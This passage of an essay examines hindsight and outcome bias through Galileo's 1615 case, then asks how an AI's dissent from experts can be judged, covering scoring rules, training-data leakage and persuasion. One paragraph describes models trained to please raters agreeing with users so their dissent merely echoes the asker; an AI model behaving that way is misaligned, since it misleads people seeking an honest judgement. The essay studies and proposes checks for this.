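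Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. According to one sentence in the account, the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated that sentence 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

Fischhoff then asked new groups to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The average rise was still 9.2 points. When he asked students to guess the answers of other people who had not known the outcome, a task close to a historian's, the rise was 8.7 points.

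Later research confirms the bias but finds it fairly small. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it probable. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average gap of 0.39 standard deviations between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. The two results nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a gap of about 0.35. A gap of 0.39 means that about 61% of the time, a random person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than a random person who does not.

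Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues that found a gap of 0.60 among 890 people. A preregistered study in Brazil by Seda and colleagues (2025), also called *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people, although an exploratory analysis of all the comparisons together found a gap of 0.12. FORRT lists another failure, from 2024, but its description is so similar to Seda's study that they may be the same. Chen's team also repeated a 1977 experiment in which people judged how probable certain research results had been, which is closer to the case of heliocentrism. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the gap in that replication as 0.40 among 608 people.

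### What reduces it?

The best-supported remedy is to explain how things could have turned out differently. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), describes a study in which physicians learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, but still some. The method can backfire if people have to think of too many alternatives, because struggling to find a tenth makes the actual outcome seem inevitable. Roese and Vohs recommend two or three at most.

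They call this remedy consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not report smaller effects. Both findings could be right if most of those studies used weaker methods, such as warning people about the bias. Even so, it would be unwise to expect the remedy to remove the bias completely.

Expertise does not generally protect against hindsight bias either. Roese and Vohs suggest that it helps mainly where experts get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do. Historians of astronomy never learn what probability the evidence of 1615 supported, so their training may not correct the bias.

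People may also fail to ignore an outcome because they see no reason to. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, asked participants whether using the correct answer would help them estimate how others had answered a question. About 70% thought it would. In another study, only people who had said they would use the answer showed hindsight bias. In a mock trial, the judge told jurors to ignore a confession because the police had recorded it without a warrant. Fewer jurors voted guilty when the judge also explained what would happen if courts allowed warrantless searches.

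This suggests that readers will find it easier to ignore the outcome if they understand why it is irrelevant. In Galileo's case, it is irrelevant because the Earth's motion, though just as real in 1500 as in 1615, gave nobody a reason to believe in it until people could observe its effects.

### Judging a decision by its result

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) separated outcome bias from hindsight bias by telling people the odds. Twenty students read about a man with heart disease whose physician chose an operation that could relieve his pain and add five years to his life, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The physician had the same information in both cases, so the ratings should have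 been the same.

Twenty students is a small sample, but the result has held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Ratings of the decision differed between endings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and still by 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

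Outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision, as Baron and Hershey point out. If nobody knows what a surgeon knew, a patient's death is some reason to suspect that the surgeon ignored a warning. Similarly, the truth of heliocentrism would be some reason to think Galileo had good grounds that are now lost. But many of his letters, notes and books survive, and he was eager to share arguments he thought strong, so a strong argument is unlikely to have been lost.

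### Evidence that came after 1615

Much of what makes heliocentrism seem obvious today was unavailable in 1615, and not all the later evidence favoured it. The table compares a moving Earth with Tycho's system.

| Year | Finding | Effect on the odds of a moving Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1617 | Galileo measures the double star Mizar | slightly lower |
| 1619 | Kepler publishes his law of periods | higher |
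| 1627 | Kepler publishes the *Rudolphine Tables* | almost unchanged |
| 1687 | Newton publishes the *Principia* | much higher |
| 1729 | James Bradley reports the aberration of starlight | close to proof |
| 1838 | Friedrich Bessel measures a star's parallax | higher, with little doubt left to remove |

Castelli drew Galileo's attention to Mizar, whose two stars are only about 15 arcseconds apart. If both were as large as the Sun, the discs Galileo saw would put them about 300 and 450 times as far away as the Sun. The Earth's motion would then shift the nearer star against the farther one by more than 7 arcminutes in half a year, about thirty times the gap between them, but the gap does not visibly change. A Copernican could reply that the two stars are at the same distance, which is true, or that both are much farther away and larger. Galileo did not publish the measurement, so it could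 have lowered almost no one's credence in heliocentrism except his own and Castelli's.

Kepler's law, which links a planet's period to its distance from the Sun, holds for the Earth too, as it should if the Earth is a planet. How much this helps Copernicus depends on what a follower of Tycho already expected. If he gave a 20% chance that the Sun moves just as a planet in the Earth's place would, he was already at 4.2 to 1 in favor of Copernicus, and the law could raise that to at most 5 to 1. If he gave it only a 2% chance, and otherwise a one in ten chance that the Earth would fit the law, the law would have moved him from about 15 to 1 to about 40 to 1.

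The *Rudolphine Tables* were much more accurate than any earlier ones, and in 1631 Gassendi saw Mercury cross the face of the Sun on the day Kepler had predicted. This was strong evidence for elliptical orbits but no evidence that the Earth moves, because Tycho's followers could use the same ellipses.

In Newton's theory, two bodies that attract each other both circle their common centre of mass, and the lighter one moves more. By comparing the Sun's pull on the planets with the Earth's pull on the Moon, he could show that the Sun is far heavier than the Earth. The lighter Earth could not hold the Sun in orbit, so physics no longer supported Tycho's system. Church Life Journal dates the end of the scientific dispute to Newton.

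While looking for parallax, Bradley discovered that an astronomer on a moving Earth has to tilt a telescope slightly in the direction of the Earth's motion to catch a star's light, just as a person walking through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forward. The Earth moves at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the tilt reaches about 20 arcseconds for every star, however distant. The direction of the tilt changes through the year. If the Earth were at rest, all the stars would have to make small yearly loops of the same width, in step with one another, for no known reason.

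Bradley also concluded that his star's parallax was less than 1 arcsecond, which put the star more than 400,000 times as far away as the Sun. Bessel finally measured a parallax for the star 61 Cygni. Over half a year, 61 Cygni shifts by about 0.6 arcseconds, roughly a hundredth of what Tycho could have noticed.

Someone who knows that Newton and Bradley's work justified confidence in heliocentrism can easily assume that the same confidence was justified in 1615. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment by Fessel and colleagues in which people repeatedly estimated the chance of an outcome as events unfolded, and later tried to reconstruct their estimates. They remembered the rises and falls quite accurately but placed each gain in confidence too early.

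### Riccioli's verdict in 1651

In 1651, thirty-six years after the cut-off, one of the best-informed astronomers in Europe still thought the Earth was at rest. Riccioli's *Almagestum Novum* reviewed 126 arguments about the Earth's motion, 49 for and 77 against. Graney summarises all of them and finds that Riccioli decided by the strength of the arguments rather than their number. Riccioli thought all 49 arguments for motion and most of the 77 against it had good answers, and he dismissed some on both sides as ignorant or silly. A few arguments against motion decided the matter for him, mainly the sizes of the stars and the missing deflection of falling balls and cannon shots. Even so, he presented his preferred system, which resembled Tycho's, only as the least absurd available.

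Another of his arguments used an experiment against Galileo. In the *Dialogue*, Galileo had suggested that a stone falling from a tower really moves at a steady speed along a circle that passes through the centre of the Earth. Let $R$ be the Earth's radius and $\omega$ the rate at which it spins. At the equator, a stone moving in this way would seem to fall with an acceleration of

$$R\omega^2\approx 0.034\text{ metres per second squared},$$

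and would take 77 seconds to fall 100 metres. A real stone takes about four and a half. Riccioli and his colleagues timed balls dropped from a tower in Bologna, using a pendulum they had calibrated against the stars while other Jesuits chanted notes to keep count. Their measurements ruled out Galileo's suggestion. This showed that Copernicans still lacked a working physics, but a moving Earth did not require that particular theory of falling.

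Riccioli's verdict is weaker evidence than his arguments. He was a Jesuit writing after the decree of 1616 and was not free to conclude that the Earth moves. The historian John Heilbron, whom Graney quotes, thinks Riccioli's opposition ultimately rested on faith. But anyone can check his arguments, and those about the stars were strong for their time.

Later writers treated Riccioli's arguments much as Fischhoff's students treated the facts about the Gurkhas. In 1820 the French astronomer Jean Baptiste Delambre gave the argument from the stars a single line, and suggested that Riccioli opposed Copernicus only out of duty. An encyclopedia of 1824 accused Riccioli of judging by the number of arguments instead of their weight. In 1870 Louis Figuier, a French science writer, called the 77 arguments "marvellously absurd" and gave one about birds as an example. Once readers knew that the stars'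 apparent discs weren't real, the best argument against Copernicus seemed irrelevant to them, and they took the weak ones to be typical.

### Why we ask about Galileo

People study Galileo's dissent because he turned out to be right about heliocentrism. Roeslin also disagreed with most astronomers and proposed his own system of the planets, but hardly anyone asks whether he was justified. A fair test of dissent has to include people like him, whose ideas were later rejected.

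Suppose that 100 scholars hold minority views, each with a 25% chance of being true. About 25 will turn out to be right and 75 wrong. If later generations remember 20 of those who were right and only 5 of those who were wrong, then 80% of the famous dissenters will have been right. In general,

$$\text{odds among the famous}=\text{odds among all}\times\frac{\text{chance of fame if right}}{\text{chance of fame if wrong}}.$$

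In the example, this is 1/3 × 12, or 4 to 1. A student who learns about dissent from textbooks will conclude that dissenters are usually right, even though three in four are wrong.

Selection also affects how people remember Galileo. A few years after 1615 he argued against the Jesuit astronomer Orazio Grassi, who placed the comet of 1618 beyond the Moon. Galileo suggested that comets might be only sunlight reflected from vapours. He was wrong about this, as he was about the tides, yet he was as scornful of his opponents as he had been over Copernicus. An estimate of how far to trust a dissenter like Galileo should include these errors as well as his successes.

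Selectively remembering dissenters who turned out to be right, such as Galileo, undermines the general lesson that a confident expert who defies the consensus is probably right. It doesn't change what the evidence of 1615 supported, because the sizes of the stars and the phases of Venus don't depend on whom we remember.

### The opposite error

Someone who learns how good the arguments against Copernicus were may overcorrect and conclude that there was no case for him at all. Lagerros's *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* deliberately overstated the case for geocentrism, which led at least one reader to that conclusion. An exaggeration can correct a group's average opinion and still mislead people who had not heard the original story or had already stopped believing it.

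Church Life Journal's account presents the story as a high-minded scientific debate with brilliant people on both sides. It adds that this version is good for science because it gives less encouragement to cranks who compare themselves to Galileo. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the version is accurate. The account also gives powerful people no leading role, although the Inquisition had forbidden Galileo to defend one side of the debate.

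Sympathy for the losing side can involve hindsight too. The same account praises Riccioli and other Jesuits for working out that a spinning Earth should deflect a cannonball, long before Coriolis, the nineteenth-century physicist after whom the effect is named. The idea impresses modern readers because the physics turned out to be correct, but it provided almost no evidence against a spinning Earth.

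Fischhoff's results suggest how large a correction is reasonable. In his experiments, learning the outcome multiplied the odds people gave it by between 1.2 and 3.5, and by about 2 on average. If hindsight has inflated the odds behind the middle estimate of 26% for heliocentrism by a factor of 2, the corrected figure is 15%. With a factor of 3.5, it is 9%. Lowering the estimate from 26% to 1% would take a factor of 35. Since children learn that the Earth moves long before they can weigh the evidence, the bias here could be larger than in an experiment about an obscure war. But a writer who knows about hindsight bias may have already allowed for it, and correcting again would be a mistake.

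### A procedure

A reader can guard against both errors by working in this order:

1. **Fix the evidence cut-off.** List what was in print or in circulation by the end of 1615, with dates. Decide on doubtful cases, such as Galileo's unpublished work on motion, before working out which side they help.
2. **Write down the likelihoods.** For each piece of evidence, estimate how probable it was if the Earth moves and if it does not. Leave the multiplication until every estimate is on paper.
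3. **Explain the other outcome.** Describe two or three ways in which the Earth could have turned out to be at rest. For example, bright stars might have taken several seconds to disappear behind the Moon, which would have shown that their discs were real.
4. **Swap the outcome.** Imagine that the Earth had turned out to be at rest while all the evidence up to 1615 stayed the same, and ask whether the verdict would still stand.

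Ideally, we would write down the likelihoods before learning the outcome, but we already know that the Earth moves. One solution is to disguise the case and show it to someone else. The description could say that theories A and B predict the same positions for every planet. Theory A requires one body to follow, by coincidence, a rule that governs five others. Theory B requires thousands of objects to be far larger than anything known, unless a new instrument produces the same false appearance for everyone who uses it. A person who doesn't recognise the theories can estimate how surprising each requirement is without knowing which theory won. Someone sympathetic to each side should check the description first, because its writer knows the outcome and could bias it.

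Writing estimates down does not reduce people's sense afterwards that they had expected the outcome. *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* (Blank, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Those who had preregistered their plans found their results about as expected as the others did, with a correlation of −0.01, according to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*. But a written estimate remains available for comparison, and other people can check whether its author changed it.

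The table applies the outcome swap to some common verdicts.

| Verdict | How it would look if the Earth had turned out to be at rest | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo was right to be certain | He dismissed the best objection without a good answer | no |
| Galileo was right to work on the theory | It was a reasonable gamble that failed | yes |
| The argument from the tides was a near miss | It ignored the Moon and contradicted his own reply about falling bodies | no |
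| The Earth's uneven speed was evidence for Copernicus | It was real evidence that happened to point the wrong way | yes |
| Bellarmine was right to doubt that anyone had proved the Earth's motion | He judged the available arguments correctly | yes |
| The Church was wrong to forbid people to defend the theory | The ban still made it harder to find out | yes |

The swap detects people who favor whichever theory won, but it does not show that a credence is correct. Someone who gives heliocentrism 1% whatever the outcome will pass, as will someone who gives it 99%. Only the likelihoods can show that both are wrong, so the reader should write them down first.

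## How can an AI's dissent be judged before the answer is known?

Someone who learns that an AI disagrees with most experts is in much the same position as a Florentine in 1615 who had heard that Galileo thought the Earth moved. The AI's dissent is easiest to judge when the AI gives an argument that anyone can check.

In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that its AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which computer scientists had used as an assumption since 1999. The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has $n$ switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

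Trying every setting of $n$ switches can take $2^n$ steps. A faster search uses the fact that each rule excludes one of the eight settings of its three switches. This leaves seven to try for every three switches, or about $7^{n/3}=1.91^n$ steps. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* lists later improvements, from $1.839^n$ in 1979 to about $1.307^n$ in 2011. For 100 switches, the 2011 search takes about 400 billion steps, compared with about $10^{30}$ for trying every setting. But each extra switch still multiplied the number of steps by a fixed factor.

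Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, supposed that this could never change. In their version there is some number $c>0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with his colleague Bill Gasarch. OpenAI's algorithm takes about

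$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The amount that multiplies $n$ in this exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so no fixed $c$ can stay below it. It shrinks slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving out a constant, it is 0.66 when $n$ is $2^{100}$ and 0.13 when $n$ is $2^{10{,}000}$.

### How strongly had experts believed it?

Gasarch drafted a note on the hypothesis about two years before the refutation and published it afterwards, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He had called the hypothesis "widely believed" and said he believed it too. His only reasons were that many people had looked for a much faster algorithm without finding one, and that it was his opinion.

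*Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), a post on another computer science blog, notes that there is little data on the odds experts give for any problem except P versus NP. That problem asks whether some algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of $n$. Most experts think that none does, or P ≠ NP. Gasarch reported a 2019 poll of 124 people on Computational Complexity (2019). About 80% of them thought P ≠ NP, as did 99% of those he judged to have thought hard about the problem. These figures do not show how sure each person was. The exponential time hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so nobody should have been more confident of it than of P ≠ NP.

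The best single figure comes from a table of credences that Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, published in 2019 and Seto reproduces. Williams gave 80% to P ≠ NP, 70% to the exponential time hypothesis, and only 25% to a stronger version of that hypothesis. The stronger version says roughly that no algorithm for the general puzzle, with rules of any length, does much better than trying every setting. Williams warned, in a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, that the numbers were not rigorous and that their order mattered more.

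Williams was more sceptical than most of his colleagues. He gave P = NP a 20% chance, which Fortnow, on Computational Complexity (2018), called nearly 20 percentage points too high. But even believers had reservations. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions like the stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis, though he did not expect anyone to disprove them soon. Williams recalled in Peterman's interview *MIT Complexity Theorist* that Impagliazzo liked to stress that he and his colleagues had deliberately proposed a hypothesis and not a conjecture. A typical expert probably gave the exponential time hypothesis a 70% to 95% chance of being true.

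The upper part of that range looks too high for the evidence. If the hypothesis was true, nobody would find a faster algorithm. If it was false, there was still some chance $q$ that nobody would have found one by 2026, so the long failure favoured the hypothesis by a factor of only $1/q$. The same reasoning applied to the missing parallax, which counted for little against heliocentrism if the stars might be very far away. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ switches and rules, far more than any computer could store. Experience with real puzzles could not have revealed such an algorithm, and experts could have allowed for that possibility in advance.

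Williams gave a better reason for doubt in the interview, based on his field's track record. Computer scientists are often surprised by how fast an algorithm can be, but when they prove that a problem is hard, they have nearly always expected it to be. He concluded that his intuitions about what algorithms can't do were unreliable, and he could argue this before anyone knew the answer.

### What a proof makes unnecessary

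OpenAI released its proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A reader of such a proof needs to know only that the checking program works and that the formal statement means what people take it to mean, not whether the AI is usually right, how it found the argument or what its makers hoped to gain. Szeider checked the formal statement and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

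Nobody in 1615 had a comparable way to check whether the Earth moves. That is an empirical question, so no proof from agreed axioms could settle it. Even watching the Moon pass in front of a bright star would only have removed an objection to the Earth's motion.

People may still learn very little from a proof that a computer accepts. According to a Chinese news report, Xu Yue's *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (2026), OpenAI asked Williams to lead the outside experts who would study the result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. They signed no secrecy agreement and took no payment. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release. Two other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

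Researchers had shown that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. The refutation removes that reason for thinking they are hard, but as Fortnow points out, they may still be. For instance, the new algorithm does not help solve the travelling salesman problem faster, because translating it into 3-SAT requires too many extra switches.

An AI's being right about 3-SAT is weak evidence that it deserves trust when it disagrees with experts about medicine or economics. When a computer can check proofs, an AI can produce a hundred bad ones for every good one and still appear never to be wrong, because the checker discards the bad ones. In a field without such a checker, nothing discards the bad arguments. OpenAI's system also supplied a proof rather than a probability, so the result is evidence about how well calibrated the experts were, but not about how well calibrated the AI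 is.

### Scoring a dissenter

When no one can yet check an answer, the best evidence for judging an AI's dissent is how its earlier disagreements with experts turned out. Questions on which it agreed with them don't help. Suppose an AI agrees with the experts on 990 questions, where they are right, and disagrees on 10, where it is wrong. It is right 99% of the time, but its record gives no reason to trust it when it disagrees.

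The fair way to compare two forecasters is to grade their probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they state what they really believe. One such rule is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so it can be used directly in Bayes' rule.

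Suppose that experts give a claim 5% and an AI gives it 30%. If the claim turns out to be true, the result favours the AI's figure by

$$\frac{0.30}{0.05}=6$$

to 1. If it turns out to be false, the result favours the experts' figure by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. These could also be the figures for the exponential time hypothesis. Williams gave a 30% chance that it was false, and if a colleague gave 5%, the refutation favours Williams by 6 to 1, even though he thought the hypothesis was probably true.

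The AI in this example also thinks that the experts are probably right. If it is calibrated, 30% of such claims will be true, and its average advantage per claim is

$$0.3\ln 6+0.7\ln\frac{0.70}{0.95}\approx 0.32.$$

The unit is the nat, which measures evidence in natural logarithms. Ten independent claims give about 3.2 nats on average. Since $e^{3.2}$ is about 25, a typical record of ten claims favours the AI's figure by about 25 to 1. The table shows how far an actual record might differ from this.

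| Claims that prove true, out of ten | What the record favours | Chance if 30% is right | Chance if 5% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | experts, 21 to 1 | 3% | 60% |
| 1 | experts, 2.6 to 1 | 12% | 32% |
| 2 | AI, 3 to 1 | 23% | 7% |
| 3 | AI, 25 to 1 | 27% | 1% |
| 4 or more | AI, over 200 to 1 | 35% | 0.1% |

If an AI disagrees with the experts in ten cases and is right in only one, its record favours the experts, even if that one success becomes famous. But even ten cases can mislead, because a calibrated AI has about a 15% chance of ending up with a record that favours the experts.

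A reader must still combine the 25 to 1 odds favoring the AI's figures over the experts' with a prior. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the AI's figures were better should raise that to about 74%. If the AI then gave a new claim a 30% chance and the experts gave it 5%, this reader should give it about 23%, the average of the two figures weighted by his trust in each.

The score also depends heavily on how confident the dissenter was. Galileo was right about the Earth's motion but wrong about the tides and the comets. Suppose other scholars gave each of his three claims a 5% chance of being true. If he had given each 30%, his record would favour him by about 3 to 1 (6 × 0.74 × 0.74). If he had given each 99%, his two errors would make the record favour the other scholars by about 450 to 1.

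A reader in 1615 did not yet know how those three disputes would end, but some others had already been settled. Galileo had been right that Jupiter has moons when Clavius still doubted it, and wrong that Saturn has two companion stars. That record was a good reason to trust what he reported seeing through a telescope, but a much weaker reason to trust his judgement about physics, where none of his disputes had been settled. Likewise, an AI's record in one field is only weak evidence about whether its dissent in another is right.

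### Which questions get an answer?

The questions that people settle are not a random sample. Fortnow remarked in 2018 that one algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easier than people thought, while showing that it is hard means ruling out infinitely many algorithms. Suppose that experts give each of 20 hardness assumptions a 90% chance of being true, and 18 are true. The experts are perfectly calibrated, but if researchers can settle only the two false assumptions, the experts will have been wrong about every assumption that was settled.

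Gasarch's score for himself is similarly hard to interpret because his assumptions were not independent. He counts four favourite assumptions about hardness. AI refuted three in about a month, and the fourth proved to be true. If they had been independent and he had given each a 90% chance, the chance of at least three failing would have been about 1 in 270, which would suggest great overconfidence. But all four were opinions about the limits of algorithms, and AI systems had just become much better at finding algorithms. Two of the refutations also appeared in the same paper. His record is therefore closer to one or two failures than to three.

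Some claims are linked even more tightly. If the exponential time hypothesis is false, its stronger version is false too, so Williams deserves no extra credit for doubting both. His table implied a 30% chance that both were false, the same as for the weaker one alone.

Independent answers may also take a long time to arrive. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* discusses Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette's 2012 analysis of 144 mathematical conjectures. Their tentative best model gave each open conjecture a 1% chance of being settled in any year. At that rate, someone following 100 disputed conjectures would need about ten years to collect ten answers. AI has made mathematics much faster, but it cannot shorten the wait to learn a drug's effects over thirty years.

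A fair test would use questions chosen in advance from a range of subjects, and only those that will be settled by a fixed date, whatever the answer is. The AI and the experts would both state their probabilities before that date.

### Remembering the answer

Testing an AI on old disputes would be much quicker, but the AI may already know how they ended. If a language model's training text includes the outcome, the model can recall it and appear to have predicted it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this temporal leakage and argue that its many forms make published results hard to trust. They add that even sound test results may not carry over to real-world forecasting.

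*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines the problem in models that read old central bank statements. A model that has read commentary from 2022 doesn't need to infer anything from a 2021 US Federal Reserve statement to judge whether inflation was about to rise.

A little leakage can make an AI appear to have excellent judgement. In the example of ten claims that experts give 5%, three of which are true, a second AI might have no insight but vaguely remember which three succeeded. It gives those 30% and agrees with the experts about the rest. The likelihood ratio in its favour over the experts is then 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 to 1, compared with the 25 to 1 that a calibrated AI would typically achieve.

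Hiding the date of a question does not solve the problem. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In one, the material given to the model contains facts from after the date of the forecast, such as later revisions to official statistics. Careful researchers can remove these. In the other, the model learned the answer during training, and cleaning the test questions does not remove that knowledge.

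One way to detect the second kind is to give the model only a date and ask what happened. *Reading or Remembering?* points out that a model can beat chance on this test without remembering the outcome. If inflation rose in most quarters of a decade, a model that always answers "rose" will do better than a coin toss. A better test compares versions of the same model whose training text ends in different years, to see whether each does better on outcomes that its text could have contained. Even this test could not show whether the models remembered individual quarters, because outcomes within the same year were too rarely mixed.

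Every general-purpose AI has been trained on many texts stating that the Earth goes round the Sun, so for heliocentrism the leakage is complete. If such a model gives heliocentrism a probability of 26% on the evidence of 1615, it may have weighed that evidence, but it may also be repeating a historian's view or adjusting down from certainty by an amount that seems suitable. People with hindsight bias have the same problem. Leakage is completely ruled out only for questions that nobody can answer until after the model's training has ended.

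Training also pulls a model towards the opinions of the people who wrote the text it learns from. If most textbooks give the same answer, the model will usually give it too, and its agreement adds almost no evidence to theirs, as with the philosophers who had all learned from Aristotle. Developers then train the model on ratings of its answers, and a rater who trusts the experts will tend to mark down an answer that contradicts them.

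This could make dissent more informative when it occurs. Suppose a model contradicts the experts in 10% of cases where they are wrong and 1% of cases where they are right. Its dissent then multiplies by 10 the odds that the experts are wrong. But raters may also reward a model for agreeing with the user, and then its dissent may only repeat the user's doubts. A simple check is to put the same question in the words of a believer, a sceptic and someone with no opinion. If the model's credence changes with the person asking, the change is not evidence about the claim.

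### Could anyone train a model on 1615?

Researchers have begun to train models only on text from before a chosen year, so that the models have no information about later events. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such family, Ranke-4B, which was trained from scratch on about 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training text for the earliest version stops at 1913, before the First World War. *History LLMs* warns that the models repeat the views in their sources, including their prejudices.

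A version for 1615 would have far less text to learn from. If European printers had issued 400,000 editions by then, averaging 40,000 words each, that would be 16 billion words, and many of the editions were reprints. Much of the text is in Latin, in old type that computers misread, and nobody has transcribed most of it. Retraining a modern model on the old books would be easier but would defeat the purpose, because the model would retain information from its original training.

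Clean text would also be hard to guarantee. A modern edition of Kepler may have a preface and notes that explain which of his ideas were right. Libraries have worked harder to digitise the books of Galileo and Kepler than those of their forgotten opponents, so even an accurate collection of old books would favour the side that won.

A small model trained on such a collection would probably repeat the physics of the universities, since most of the books taught it, and its answer on heliocentrism would then just copy the consensus. It would be more useful to ask the model how surprising each piece of evidence would be if the Earth moved and if it did not. Its makers could also test its calibration on other questions that were open in 1615 and have since been settled, such as whether a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast, or whether a bright star vanishes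 instantly behind the Moon. If it did well on many of these, the probability it gave to heliocentrism would deserve some weight.

### What developers ask of their models

An AI company has to decide what its model should do when the evidence seems to conflict with official opinion. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the company's wishes for its Claude models, asks Claude in the January 2026 version to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. In 1615, this would have meant giving the Earth's motion a probability of perhaps 26%, when the universities gave it almost none and Galileo was certain of it.

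Anthropic wants Claude to be free to reach unusual conclusions but to keep a very strong default of behaving conventionally. This resembles the difference between believing that the Earth probably moves and changing the Church's interpretation of Scripture, which Bellarmine thought required much stronger evidence.

In the 2025 versions of a similar document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly, in proportion to the evidence, and with particular attention to those backed by reliable sources. A model following this in 1615 would have explained the systems of Ptolemy, Tycho and Copernicus and the best arguments for each. But its answer would have depended heavily on which sources it counted as reliable, since nearly all the respected ones were on the same side.

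The Model Spec also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This order is sensible, but it does not settle how much a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes score 4, 3, 0, −1 and −2 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 1.6 points from a confident answer and 1.4 from a hedged one, so it should sound certain. If a confident wrong answer loses 6 points instead of 2, a confident answer averages 0 points and the model should hedge. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem because the model's expected score is best when it states its actual confidence of 60%.

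Neither company can make its model calibrated by asking it to be. Telling a model to follow the evidence even when it contradicts official opinion helps only if the model judges evidence well, and otherwise does harm. We can learn how well it judges only from its record in disagreements that have since been settled.

### Being convinced by an AI

The more persuasive an AI is, the less reliably people can judge its dissent by whether its argument convinces them, though they will be tempted to do so without such a record. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

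Being convinced by someone is strong evidence that he is right only if he convinces people much more often when he is right than when he is wrong. A clumsy arguer might convince 40% of listeners when he is right and 5% when he is wrong, so being convinced by him multiplies the odds that he is right by 8. A brilliant arguer might convince 80% when he is right and 60% when he is wrong, so being convinced by him multiplies the odds by only about 1.3.

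Readers are less likely to be misled by an argument if they can check its steps, but it can still mislead them by what it leaves out. Galileo's *Considerations* did this by omitting Tycho's theory. It helps to have a second AI argue the other side, and to ask both AIs which rival theories the first one ignored.

Researchers can also measure how much evidence an AI's persuasiveness provides on a given question. They can randomly assign people to two groups and have the AI argue for the claim to one group and against it to the other. If it convinces 70% of each group, being convinced by it is no evidence about which side is right.
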